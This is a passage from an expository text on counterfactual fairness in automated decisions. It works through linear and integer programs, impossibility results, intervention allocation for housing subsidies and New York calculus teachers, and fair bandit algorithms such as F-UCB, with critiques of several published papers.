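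If none of these remedies is available, the office should report that no acceptable fair policy exists, and identify the rule that causes the conflict and the people it affects. In this example, those people are the applicants with U of at least 8 but below 18. Such a report is more useful to lawmakers than raising the tolerance until the policy passes.

### Adding a budget

The statute applies to each case separately, but a budget links the cases, because money spent on one applicant is not available for another. Nilforoshan and colleagues show how to use a linear program to find the best fair policy within a budget. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software can solve very large ones.

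Call each combination of group and features a record, and number the records. For record i,

- pᵢ is the share of applicants who have it;
- uᵢ is the value of approving such an applicant instead of refusing;
- qᵢⱼ is the probability that the applicant would have had record j in the other group;
- πᵢ is the probability of approval, which the program has to find.

The program is then:

maximise Σᵢ pᵢuᵢπᵢ

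subject to

- Σᵢ pᵢπᵢ ≤ b, where b is the largest share of applicants the budget can cover;
- πᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼπⱼ for every i, which is the fairness requirement;
- πᵢ = 0 for every record at which approval is not allowed;
- 0 ≤ πᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Nilforoshan and colleagues' linear program doesn't set the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero, but it stays linear if we add those constraints. It also stays linear if we allow a tolerance for fairness, which replaces each fairness equality with two inequalities. A third action, such as referral, needs its own unknown probability for each record. If the law only forbids approvals, the program always has a solution, because refusing everyone satisfies every constraint. If the law also requires some approvals, there may be no solution. The software can detect this, which gives the office proof that no policy is both fair and legal.

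Suppose the office has 600 applicants, 100 for each combination of group and U (5, 15 or 25), and enough money for 300 approvals. As before, it gains 1 for approving a claim with U of at least 10 and loses 1 for approving any other claim. The solutions below approve only claims with U of at least 10.

| Constraints | Approvals inside the group | Approvals outside the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
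| Budget and statute | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Budget and fairness | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Budget, statute and fairness | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Budget, statute and fairness with τ = 0.1 | 100 | 110 | 210 |

If only the budget and the fairness requirement applied, the office could approve everyone with U = 25 and half of those with U = 15, chosen by lottery. Within this budget, neither the statute nor the fairness requirement alone reduces the number of approvals, but together they reduce it by a third and leave money for 100 people unspent.

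Solving the program is much easier than finding its inputs, especially the counterfactual probabilities qᵢⱼ. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that historical data or randomised trials may supply them in some settings, though usually with substantial difficulty. An office without these probabilities might have to estimate its fair action sets from feedback as it makes decisions.

### Why a fair policy can become a lottery

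Nilforoshan and colleagues applied their program to the college described earlier, whose committee sees only race and the test score. They simulated 100,000 hypothetical applicants, a third of them from an underrepresented target group, and let the college admit half. Their equations imply an average test score of 51 in the target group and 60 outside it. If admitted, a target-group applicant with average preparation for that group has a 50 percent chance of graduating, compared with 73 percent for an applicant with average preparation among those outside it. The college values each expected graduate at 1 and each admission from the target group at an extra ¼.

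The best counterfactually fair policy admitted every applicant with probability ½, regardless of race or score. The best policy under path-specific fairness, which prohibited only the effect of race through opportunities and then the test score, did the same.

This happens because the committee cannot tell what score an applicant would have had in the other group. A proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues goes roughly as follows.

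1. Take any fair policy and find the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 70 percent.
2. Fairness requires her average chance, over all the scores she might have had in the other group, to be 70 percent as well. Nobody's chance exceeds 70 percent, so the average can reach it only if each of those scores gives exactly 70 percent.
3. If she might have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 70 percent chance.
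4. Anyone else in her own group would therefore have had a 70 percent chance in the other group, whatever their score there. Fairness requires them to have the same chance now.

The policy must therefore give everyone the same probability of admission, and the number of places determines how high that probability can be. Under the full theorem, the policy can vary with features that A does not affect. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a fair policy could admit people by age but still not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this an unintended consequence of the mathematics.

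The proof assumes that an applicant could have had any score if they had been in the other group, but its conclusion can hold even when only a few scores are possible. In the variant of the benefits office where only some group members lose ten points, suppose U is 5, 15 or 25 and two thirds of people would lose the points if they belonged to the group.

- A group member who scored 45 must have U = 5 and would have scored 55 outside the group. These two records need the same chance of approval.
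- Someone who scored 55 outside the group would have scored 45 or 55 inside it, so Ana's record needs that chance too.
- Ana would have scored 55 or 65 outside the group, so Tom's record also needs it. The links continue up to the highest score, 75.

All the applicants must have the same chance of approval. The statute forbids approving anyone who scored 45, so if it applies as well, that chance is zero and the office has to refuse even the applicants who scored 75. When the record determined U, the statute blocked fair approval only for people with U below 18.

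Even a small tolerance makes a large difference here. If each person's actual chance of approval can differ by up to 5 percentage points from their average counterfactual chance, solving the linear program without a budget gives these maximum chances of approval at the scores where the statute permits it.

| Score | Inside the group | Outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 75 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

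The permitted differences add up from one linked record to the next, so applicants with the highest scores have about an even chance of approval. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues and argue that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate fairness constraints. Approximate fairness may still lead to worse decisions, but in this example it avoids the worst result, in which the office can approve nobody.

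### Averaging over the latent factor

In this variant, averaging over the plausible values of U, as the FairLearning algorithm does, made the decision about Ana depend on her group. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this for everyone. By the lemma about non-descendants, a function of U itself is fair, but the office calculates its estimate of U from the score and A. A policy based on that estimate is therefore still based on the record, and by the argument above, any such policy is fair only if it gives everyone the same chance.

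Suppose the office instead draws one plausible value of U at random and approves the claim if that value is at least 10. Ana's chance of approval is now two thirds in both worlds, so the policy is fair to her. The office can tell from Tom's score that his U is 15, so it is certain to approve him. If he were in the group, he would have scored 55 with probability two thirds, which gives a two-thirds chance of approval, or 65 with probability one third, which guarantees approval. His chance would then be ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ = 7/9, so the policy is unfair to him.

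Silva's bell-curve example has the same problem. Suppose a college rates applicants by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average, and the correlation between a person's rating in their own group and the rating they would have had in the other is 0.8. An applicant rated 1 in her own group would have an average rating of 0.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the college admits everyone rated at least 0.5, it admits her, but she would have had about a 69 percent chance of admission in the other group.

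### The exception for a constant shift

The lottery result does not apply if membership changes everyone's score by the same known amount. Each record then has exactly one counterpart in the other group, and a policy is fair if its two cut-offs differ by that amount, so the benefits office in the original example could use cut-offs of 50 and 60. The lottery result also does not apply if records are linked one-to-one in some other way, such as by the matched ranks that Zhang and colleagues assume. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ between people.

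In the paper's simulation, the lottery depends on one term in the equation for test scores, the product of an applicant's opportunities and preparation. Without that term, leaving the target group would raise every score by exactly 8 points, and the college could use two cut-offs 8 points apart. With the term, the increase is 9 points plus the applicant's levels of opportunity and preparation, which the committee does not observe. Some variation of this kind is reasonable to expect, but the theorem does not account for its size.

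*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) shows how abrupt the change is. In its first example, a grade equals ability plus a fixed amount of discrimination, so subtracting the discrimination gives a fair policy. The paper then adds a separate random error for each group. If the correlation between the two errors is below 1, only a policy that ignores grades is counterfactually fair. Requiring exact equality therefore rules out using grades at a correlation of 0.999, just as it does at 0. In the rating example above, at a correlation of 0.999, only applicants within about a tenth of a standard deviation of the cut-off would be at real risk of a different decision. A limit on the average disparity would distinguish these situations.

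### When every stakeholder prefers another policy

Suppose a college has 200 places and two groups of 200 applicants each. In each group, 100 applicants have an 80 percent chance of graduating if admitted, and the other 100 have a 40 percent chance. A lottery would, on average, admit 100 people from the target group and produce 120 graduates. The college could instead admit all 100 of the stronger applicants in the target group, 10 of the weaker ones, and 90 of the stronger applicants outside it. This policy would admit 110 people from the target group and produce 156 graduates on average. Anyone who wants more graduates, with or without a preference for diversity, would choose it over the lottery.

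A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the budget allows an alternative that every stakeholder in a specified class prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a class of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank applicants within each group in the same order, but who may disagree about how much diversity is worth. For this class, the researchers prove that, for almost every population, every policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" has a technical meaning close to "with probability 1", so exceptions can exist but have essentially no chance of arising at random.

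If a college rejects one applicant and admits another from the same group whom every stakeholder ranks lower, swapping them improves the policy for every stakeholder. A policy that can't be improved this way must therefore have a cut-off for each group. With two groups, the college can choose only one cut-off, because the budget then determines the other. But fairness imposes many equations, one for each kind of applicant. Even if a pair of cut-offs satisfied them all, a slight change in the population would break at least one.

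The theorem also assumes that the values of admitting someone in the actual and counterfactual worlds vary together continuously, and that neither determines the other. The original benefits office does not meet this assumption, because one score determines the other. If that office has enough money and no statute applies, approving everyone with U of at least 10 is both fair and optimal.

### Testing the assumptions about stakeholders

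The college in the simulation counts graduates among the people it admits. But rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere, so an education ministry might care more about how many additional graduates each admission produces. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' equations, admission raises the chance of graduating from 44 to 56 percent for someone whose preparation is 0.25, but only from 82 to 88 percent for someone whose preparation is 2. The ministry could therefore rank applicants differently from the college. If it did, it would fall outside the class. The theorem could still apply to a group of ministries that all use the same ranking, but it does not guarantee that the college and the ministry would prefer the same alternative.

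Another assumption is that the value of a policy is the sum of its values for individuals. Nilforoshan and colleagues leave out peer effects, although they note that diversity may help students to graduate. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) lists several complications with adding up values in this way. The downsides of a decision may differ between people, the decision-maker may dislike risk, and scarce resources may justify giving some groups priority. The value of a decision about one person may also depend on decisions about others. This is the most serious complication for the theorem, because swapping two applicants could then change the value of admitting everyone else.

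Nobody in the class values equal treatment for its own sake. A stakeholder who believes that an applicant's chances should not depend on race may prefer the fair policy even if it produces fewer graduates and less diversity. The theorem shows that fairness leads to worse results by the standards of people who care only about who gets in. Whether equal treatment justifies those results is a moral question.

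Finally, an alternative counts as available if it fits the budget, even if the law forbids it. The policies that do best on both graduation and diversity generally use different cut-offs for different races. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, though they may consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life. An American college could not simply adopt such cut-offs, and using one cut-off for everyone would, in the simulation, admit fewer people from the target group than the lottery does. An institution should therefore check that it is allowed to use the better alternative before rejecting a fair policy as dominated.

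### Replies to the critique

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the constraint and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, with any preference for diversity included in the objective. They acknowledge that the institution would still have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people want from those decisions.

Silva argues, without responding to this critique by name, that counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction may use and is compatible with any objective and any further constraints. Decisions about scarce places also depend on the other applicants, and the 2017 definition was not designed to handle that dependence. A college could start with fair predictions and then apply a separate rule, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva admits that the 2017 paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

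This reply narrows what the definition guarantees. It does not help an office that must justify its decision about Ana, because a decision based on a fair prediction can still be unfair. The mathematical difficulty also remains, because under the same conditions a prediction calculated from the record must be constant too. Silva adds that it is useful to know when fairness and the other constraints cannot all hold at once, as in the case of Ana and Tom.

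Jørgensen and colleagues accept the theorem and apply the fairness requirement to the objective instead of the policy that maximises it. They first choose essential features, which would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if strongly correlated with A. An objective is fair if someone who already knew these features could not do better on it by also learning A.

They illustrate this with an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. That number depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours they work, and parental leave reduces the hours. Even if the employer knew how good an applicant's future work would be, it would gain by guessing who will take leave, so the objective is unfair. Measuring hours relative to the average for people with the same leave status removes that incentive. A counterfactual fairness test would not detect the problem, because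 future leave doesn't affect the application the employer reads.

In an admissions simulation with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places, Jørgensen and colleagues treated a mathematics test score as the only essential feature. They then looked for an adjustment that would make the objective fair in their sense. The adjustment they found lowered the value of admitting a majority applicant by 0.07 graduates.

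| | Original objective | Adjusted objective |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority applicants admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

With the adjustment, 2,057 more minority applicants gained a place and 97 fewer students graduated overall. Over 100 repetitions, the average loss was 76 graduates. This compares well with a lottery, and because the method changes only the weight on diversity, the resulting policy is still not Pareto dominated.

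The result depends heavily on the choice of essential features. If graduation were the essential feature, the original objective would already be fair and nothing would change. Jørgensen and colleagues regard the choice as an ethical judgement. They also concede that, when the data are poor, the method can recommend a policy that seems unfair. For example, an employer hiring for heavy physical work who knew only the applicants' hair length would use it to guess their strength.

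At the benefits office, this approach would take the statute as given. Suppose the strength of the claim, U, is the essential feature. The office's objective is then fair because it depends only on U. The office always has a policy to follow as long as every applicant has at least one allowed action. The best lawful policy approves Tom and refuses or refers Ana. Tom keeps his benefit, but Ana still does not get the benefit she would have received if she were not in the group.

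## Allocating limited interventions to reduce unfair advantage

A fair decision can still lead to an unfair outcome, as when approval was worth 80 to Ana but would have been worth 100 outside her group. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) try to change such outcomes directly. Their decision-maker cannot set people's incomes or exam results but can pay for a limited number of interventions that improve them, such as housing subsidies or extra teachers, and must choose who gets one. The published version, *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a law school, which controls admissions but not what its graduates earn five years later.

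### The objective and the limit

Let dᵢ be 1 if person i receives an intervention and 0 if not, and let d be the full list of these choices. Yᵢ(a, d) is the outcome person i would have as a member of group a under that list, and higher values are better. The decision-maker chooses d to

maximise Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, d) | aᵢ, xᵢ]

subject to

- Σᵢ dᵢ ≤ b, where b is the number of interventions the budget covers;
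- E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, d) | aᵢ, xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, d) | aᵢ, xᵢ] ≤ τ for every person i and every other group a′.

The left side of the second constraint is the person's counterfactual privilege, which is how much better off they are than they would have been in another group if the same people had received interventions. Because the interventions stay the same, any difference comes from how the world responds to them. Outcome fairness, by contrast, lets the policy treat the person differently if they had belonged to another group.

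The objective is needed because limiting privilege does not by itself make anyone better off. Kusner and colleagues point out that a policy could remove all unfairness by crashing the economy until everyone had zero income.

### One housing subsidy

Their main example has two people, one from a minority and one from the majority, and a single subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport. Y is a person's total income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars:

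Y = X + 100d + 50d × (1 if majority, 0 if minority) + U

X measures professional qualifications, and U averages zero. The subsidy adds 150 for the majority member but only 100 for the minority member, because of discrimination.

| Who gets the subsidy | Added to total income | Majority member's privilege | Minority member's privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Minority member | 100 | 0 | −50 |
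| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising total income gives the subsidy to the majority member. A limit of τ = 40 on the gain from belonging to the majority rules this out, because that person's gain would be 50. The subsidy then goes to the minority member, and total income is 50 lower, or $50,000 over ten years.

Kusner and colleagues say that the majority member gets the subsidy if the minority member's qualifications are less than 50 units higher. This condition does not follow from their equation. The total income is X₁ + X₂ + 150 if the majority member gets the subsidy and X₁ + X₂ + 100 if the minority member does. The qualifications cancel, so the majority member gets the subsidy however well qualified the other person is. The condition would be correct if the decision-maker compared only the recipient's income (X₁ + 100 against X₂ + 150), but the objective adds up both incomes.

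The decision-maker can solve the problem for a range of τ values and report the trade-off, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, rather than commit to one value. In this example, the trade-off changes only at τ = 50. Any limit from 0 up to just below 50 reduces the total benefit by 50, and a limit of 50 or more doesn't reduce it.

### Why the limit is one-sided

A limit on the absolute difference would look more like the original definition of counterfactual fairness, but Kusner and colleagues reject it because it penalises people who would have done better had their race been different. The minority member's privilege with the subsidy is −50, which has an absolute value above 40, so this limit would forbid giving the subsidy to either person.

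The one-sided limit still applies to members of every group, and it counts a person's whole advantage, including any part that existed before the intervention. Suppose majority members earn 60 more whatever happens, and the subsidy adds 100 for any recipient. Every majority member then has a privilege of 60 under every allocation, so no allocation meets a limit of 40. Kusner and colleagues discuss a case like this and conclude that the problem is the intervention, which cannot narrow the gap. Because no algorithm can fix this, the decision-maker has to find a different intervention.

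The limit can also direct help to the wrong person. Suppose the head start is still 60 and τ = 40, but the subsidy adds 150 for a minority member and 100 for a majority member. Giving it to the minority member would add the most income and help the person who is behind, but it would leave the majority member's privilege at 60, which breaks the limit. If the majority member gets the subsidy instead, their privilege falls to 10, because the subsidy would have added 50 more had they been in the minority. The only permitted allocation is therefore to subsidise the person who is already ahead. Before using the limit, a decision-maker should check whether the intervention works better for the disadvantaged group.

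### Leaving out the descendants of A

The housing equation treats qualifications, X, as unaffected by group membership. Suppose instead that belonging to the majority adds 20 to X through better schooling. A majority member with the subsidy is then 70 better off than they would have been in the minority, but holding X fixed in the calculation gives only 50. Calculating the other 20 for a particular person requires a structural equation for X, and such equations generally rest on assumptions that even a randomised trial cannot test.

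Kusner and colleagues avoid this by estimating privilege with a model that leaves out every observed descendant of A except the outcome. (The 2018 text mistakenly says "non-descendants" here.) Without X in the model, the 20 is included in the difference between majority and minority recipients, so the estimate is 70. This works only if nothing else that influences both group membership and income distorts the comparison. The objective can still use every feature, because it concerns people only as members of their actual groups. The method therefore needs two equations for Y, one with all the features and one without the descendants of A. In principle, experiments could supply both.

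This makes the estimate less individual. At the benefits office, the only recorded feature is the score, which A affects, so everyone in Ana's group would have the same estimated privilege under the same treatment, whatever their score.

### When one person's subsidy affects another

So far, each person's income has depended only on their own subsidy. Under interference, an intervention for one person also changes other people's outcomes. Kusner and colleagues imagine that when majority members leave a neighbourhood, property prices fall and the area declines. They therefore add a term to the equation that subtracts 10 from the income of each person without a subsidy for every majority member who receives one.

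They say that interference makes the problem worse. It does harm the people left behind, but it also weakens the case for choosing the majority member. If six people in the neighbourhood go without, subsidising the majority member adds 150 − 60 = 90 in total, while subsidising a minority member adds 100. Maximising the total would then favour the minority member even without a limit.

The 2019 version uses different numbers, for annual income in five years.

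| Who gets the subsidy | Majority member's income | Minority member's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Minority member | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

Both allocations have the same total, so the objective ranks them equally. Kusner and colleagues conclude that a limit of τ = 0 permits only the second allocation. They treat the two people as counterfactual versions of each other and subtract the other person's income from the recipient's, which gives $90,000 in the first row and −$10,000 in the second.

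This subtraction does not match their definition, which keeps the person's own subsidy the same in both worlds, so a recipient should be compared with a recipient. With the subsidy, the majority member has $100,000 and the minority member $50,000. Without it, they have $60,000 and $10,000. If the two people are interchangeable apart from race, the majority member's privilege is $50,000 under either allocation, and a limit of zero rules out both. A better reason to prefer the second allocation is that it leaves the poorer person with $50,000 instead of $10,000 without reducing their combined total.

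### Turning the problem into an integer program

Interference makes the best allocation hard to find, because the value of each intervention depends on who else gets one. The linear program for fair decisions does not apply directly, because it adds up a separate value for each case and allows fractional probabilities, whereas here each person either gets an intervention or does not.

Kusner and colleagues make the problem linear again by listing the possible combinations of interventions. Suppose person i's outcome depends on their own intervention and one neighbour's. There are four combinations: neither person gets an intervention, only i does, only the neighbour does, or both do. The model gives i's expected outcome for each. The program then adds an indicator hᵢⱼ for each combination j, equal to 1 if that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. Person i's expected outcome is the sum of each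 indicator times the expected outcome for its combination, which is linear in the indicators. The limit on privilege becomes linear in the same way.

Three rules keep the indicators consistent with the allocation.

- If combination j includes an intervention for person k, then hᵢⱼ ≤ dₖ.
- If it includes no intervention for person k, then hᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − dₖ.
- Each person's indicators add up to 1.

For example, if only person i gets an intervention, the first two rules force the indicators for the other three combinations to 0, and the third rule sets the remaining indicator to 1.

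The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Kusner and colleagues want an exact solution because an approximate one could be unfair where the best one is fair. The number of combinations of interventions doubles with each additional neighbour, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In the schools experiment described below, each school's outcome depends on its own intervention and those of five neighbours. That gives 64 combinations per school, or 22,080 for 345 schools, and the software solved each setting in less than five minutes.

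Integer programs also suit other fairness goals. *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) uses one to find the fairest allocation on the Pareto frontier, which rules out achieving fairness by making everyone worse off.

### Calculus teachers in New York

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on data about 345 public high schools in New York City, mostly from a federal civil rights survey. They assumed that no school initially offered calculus and that the US Department of Education could pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of them. The outcome was the share of a school's students who take the SAT or ACT, the college entrance exams.

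Students can often take classes at nearby schools, so a teacher at one school may help its neighbours. In the model, a school's expected exam-taking depends on four things:

- how close the nearest school with a funded calculus teacher is, which may be the school itself;
- how close the nearest school with other college-level classes is;
- how many full-time counsellors the school has;
- a baseline level.

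The size of each effect depends on the school's racial makeup. Because only the nearest funded teacher counts, funding two teachers close together has little more effect than funding one.

In this experiment, A describes a school rather than a person. The 2018 version classified each school by its majority race (Black, Hispanic or white). The 2019 version used the proportion of each group and compared every school with imaginary versions of itself whose students all belonged to one group.

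| | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | all 25 teachers go to majority-white schools | 23 of 25 go to majority-white schools |
| Strict limit | τ = 0.046: majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools | τ = 0.034: majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools |
| Looser limit | τ = 0.084: more majority-white schools, fewer majority-Black | τ = 0.097: more majority-white schools, fewer majority-Hispanic |

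A limit of 0.046 means that a school's racial makeup may raise exam-taking by at most 4.6 percentage points. Under this limit, some of the teachers went to schools in low-income areas such as the North Bronx. In both versions, the strict limit moved teachers away from majority-white schools. When the limit was loosened, majority-Black schools lost teachers in one version and majority-Hispanic schools lost them in the other, so how a modeller records race can affect which disadvantaged group gets help.

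The model also holds counsellors and other college-level classes fixed when it changes a school's majority race. If majority-white schools have more counsellors because of who attends them, the limit does not count that advantage. Kusner and colleagues say they aim to define fairness for a given causal model, not to estimate one. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about where New York should send teachers.

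The limit can only lower the total benefit or leave it unchanged. Kusner and colleagues show the size of the loss in a graph but give no numbers. A later comparison measured the loss on newer data.

### Reducing measured disparity instead

That comparison comes from *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) by Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, who later proposed the backtracking approach. Their method starts from a measured gap between groups and searches for the interventions that shrink it most. It does not consider what would have happened to a school or person of another race.

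The method uses race only to divide people into groups. The model estimates how an intervention at each school would change the outcome for each group there, and the program minimises the sum of the gaps between the groups' average outcomes. This avoids much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the causal model has no arrow from race to any other variable. The method still needs a causal model of the intervention, and Bynum and colleagues warn that this model must not contain several features that together define a social category.

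In an introductory example, an employer wants to narrow an 8-point gap between two gender groups' application rates and can host a booth at one of two university career fairs. A booth at the first fair would leave the gap at about 8 points, while a booth at the second would reduce it to 6, so the employer chooses the second.

For the comparison, Bynum and colleagues collected data on 490 New York schools for 2017–18, used seven racial and ethnic categories, and set a budget of 100 teachers. About 25 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students took the exams, compared with 40 percent of Asian students. The table gives the percentage change in expected exam-taking for all students and for four of the groups, followed by the total disparity.

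| Allocation | All | Black | Hispanic | White | Two or more races | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new teachers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.429 |
| Minimise disparity | +0.657 | +1.76 | +0.24 | +0.42 | −1.35 | 1.386 |
| Minimise disparity, no group loses | +0.848 | +1.78 | +0.54 | +0.74 | 0 | 1.394 |
| Maximise benefit, τ = 0.567 | +0.953 | +1.20 | +0.69 | +1.46 | +0.43 | 1.435 |
| Maximise benefit, no limit | +0.971 | +1.21 | +0.72 | +1.48 | +0.47 | 1.435 |

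The limit on privilege, 0.567, reduced the total gain by about 2 percent. That limit allows an advantage of up to 57 percentage points, far more than the 15-point difference between the groups' actual rates. It was also the smallest limit that any allocation could meet, because new calculus teachers could not lower the estimated advantage any further. A limit this loose excludes very little, so the small loss is no evidence that a strict limit would also reduce the gain only slightly.

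Maximising the benefit slightly increased disparity, with or without the limit. Minimising disparity reduced it by 3 percent but left students of two or more races worse off. Bynum and colleagues note that understanding why extra calculus teachers would harm this group would require a full analysis of the fitted model. When they added a rule that no group's average could decrease, disparity fell by 2.4 percent and the total gain was 13 percent below the maximum. They consider this version the most effective at reducing disparities where it matters most. It helped Black students more than the other methods did, but Hispanic students, whose exam-taking was just as low, gained less than they did when the program maximised the total.

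Minimising a gap can also mean withholding help. In the housing example, if the two people start with equal incomes, any subsidy creates a gap, so the method would give it to nobody. If the minority member starts 100 behind, the method gives her the subsidy and closes the gap. Bynum and colleagues offer an alternative objective that avoids levelling down by bringing every group up to a minimum rate and ignoring differences above it.

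The method also treats the whole measured gap as unfair, whatever caused it. The result depends on how the user divides the population. When Bynum and colleagues divided students by gender as well as race, making 14 groups instead of seven, the program chose a noticeably different set of schools. A user who accepts counterfactuals about race can add the limit on privilege to this program as a constraint.

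## Learning which actions are fair while making decisions

The allocation methods above rely on estimates of what each action would achieve for people in each group. An office that has just introduced an action has no such estimates for it, and can get them only by taking the action and recording what happens. It therefore has to make decisions about real people while still learning which actions work and which are fair.

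### One result per case

Researchers model this situation as a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines learns about each one only by playing it. Cases reach the office one at a time. For each case, the office sees the person's features x and group a, chooses an action d from the allowed set C(x), and likewise observes a reward R only for that action.

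Suppose the office has approved Ana's claim and wants her to collect the money within a month. Delays often prevent members of her group from doing this. The office can send her a letter, phone her or visit her at home. R is 1 if she collects in time and 0 otherwise.

Always choosing the action with the best record so far is risky, because an action with a poor record may only have been unlucky in a few early cases. The office therefore has to use some cases to explore other actions. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best permitted action. If regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of cases, the loss per case shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 100 over 10,000 cases would grow to 1,000 over a million cases, which is a tenth as much per case.

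Fairness here concerns the outcome. The disparity of action d is

Δ(x, d) = E[R | a, x, d] − E[R | a′, x′, d]

where x′ again stands for the person's counterfactual features. An action is fair if the size of Δ is at most τ. The action is the same in both worlds, as in Kusner and colleagues' limit on privilege, but this limit applies in both directions.

If the office phones Ana, it does not learn what a letter would have achieved, but it can estimate this by sending letters to similar applicants. It can never observe what would have happened if Ana belonged to a different group, so it has to estimate the disparity by combining a causal model with rewards from people in their actual groups.

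### F-UCB

Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021) propose the F-UCB algorithm in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*. UCB stands for upper confidence bound.

1. Use the causal graph to find a small set of variables that carries all the influence of the person's features and the action on the reward. Calculate the average past reward for each combination of their values.
2. For each action, use these averages to estimate the person's reward in each group. The size of the difference is the estimated disparity.
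3. Give each estimate a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate.
4. Keep only the actions whose estimated disparity plus its margin is at most τ.
5. Of these, take the action with the highest estimated reward plus its margin. Record the result and update the averages.

The second step assumes that the office already knows how A and each action affect the variables in the set. It also assumes that A does not affect the person's other recorded features. If A does affect them, F-UCB can only bound the disparity.

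Suppose τ is 0.1 and the office has these estimates for Ana.

| Action | Estimated reward | Estimated disparity | Highest plausible disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Phone call | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Home visit | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.17 |

The letter and the phone call pass the fairness test, and the office phones Ana because the call's reward could be as high as 0.52, compared with 0.51 for the letter. Adding the margin to the reward favours actions the office knows less about, while adding it to the disparity makes those actions less likely to pass the test. The home visit is therefore excluded even though its estimated disparity is within the tolerance.

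The margins are wide at the start, so there may be no action that passes. Huang and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists, one whose disparity is within τ in every case. Their upper bound on regret grows roughly as √T divided by the safe policy's slack, which is τ minus its disparity. If τ = 0.1, the bound is about ten times as high for a safe policy with a disparity of 0.09 as for one with no disparity.

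The office has to know which policy is safe, not just that one exists. *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2025) raises this problem and notes that the earlier analysis behind F-UCB's proof requires a known safe action. If the office already knew that letters were fair, it could send them until another action passed.

### The F-UCB experiments

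Huang and colleagues tested F-UCB on a simulated email campaign. For each user, the algorithm chose a product, a purpose and a time to send the email, and the reward depended on features such as how well the email suited the user. Across 5,000 rounds, they compared F-UCB with three methods that have no fairness constraint.

| τ | F-UCB's regret | Unfair decisions by the other methods | Unfair decisions by F-UCB |
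|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 3,030 to 3,473 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 364 | 1,383 to 1,818 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 355 | 482 to 739 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 318 | 141 to 234 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 314 | 18 to 47 | 0 |

F-UCB's regret falls as τ rises because Huang and colleagues compare it with the best policy, fair or unfair. The √T limit cannot hold in general under that comparison, because if the best policy is unfair, a fair method loses some reward in every round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

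A second experiment matched people from a census dataset with 16 types of YouTube video. It compared F-UCB with Fair-LinUCB, which aims at fairness between groups. Over 5,000 rounds, Fair-LinUCB made 2,053 unfair recommendations at a tolerance of τ = 0.1 and 6 at τ = 0.5. F-UCB made none at any tolerance. F-UCB's regret fell from 361 to 296 as τ rose, but stayed above Fair-LinUCB's, which was about 250.

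The counts of unfair decisions in the email experiment are questionable. According to the equations in the paper's appendix, changing a user's gender alters the expected reward by less than 0.02, whichever email the user receives. Every email was therefore fair at τ = 0.1, and the thousands of decisions counted as unfair must reflect estimates or margins of error rather than true disparities.

With the paper's settings, F-UCB's margin on the disparity in round t is at least √(16 ln t / t), which is still 0.165 in round 5,000. So no policy could have passed the test at τ = 0.1 after the first round. The experiment behind F-UCB's results must have used a narrower margin or a fallback that the paper does not describe.

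### Causal logistic bandits

F-UCB needs a separate average for every combination of values, and ten yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations. A causal logistic bandit replaces the averages with a single formula:

P(R = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Here v is a weighted sum of features describing the person, their group and the action. The office knows the features but has to learn the weights. If v is 0.5 for Ana and would be 0.9 if she were not in her group, her chance of collecting in time is 62 percent instead of 71 percent, a disparity of 9 percentage points. The same weights apply to real and counterfactual cases, so the office can use results from real cases to help predict counterfactual ones.

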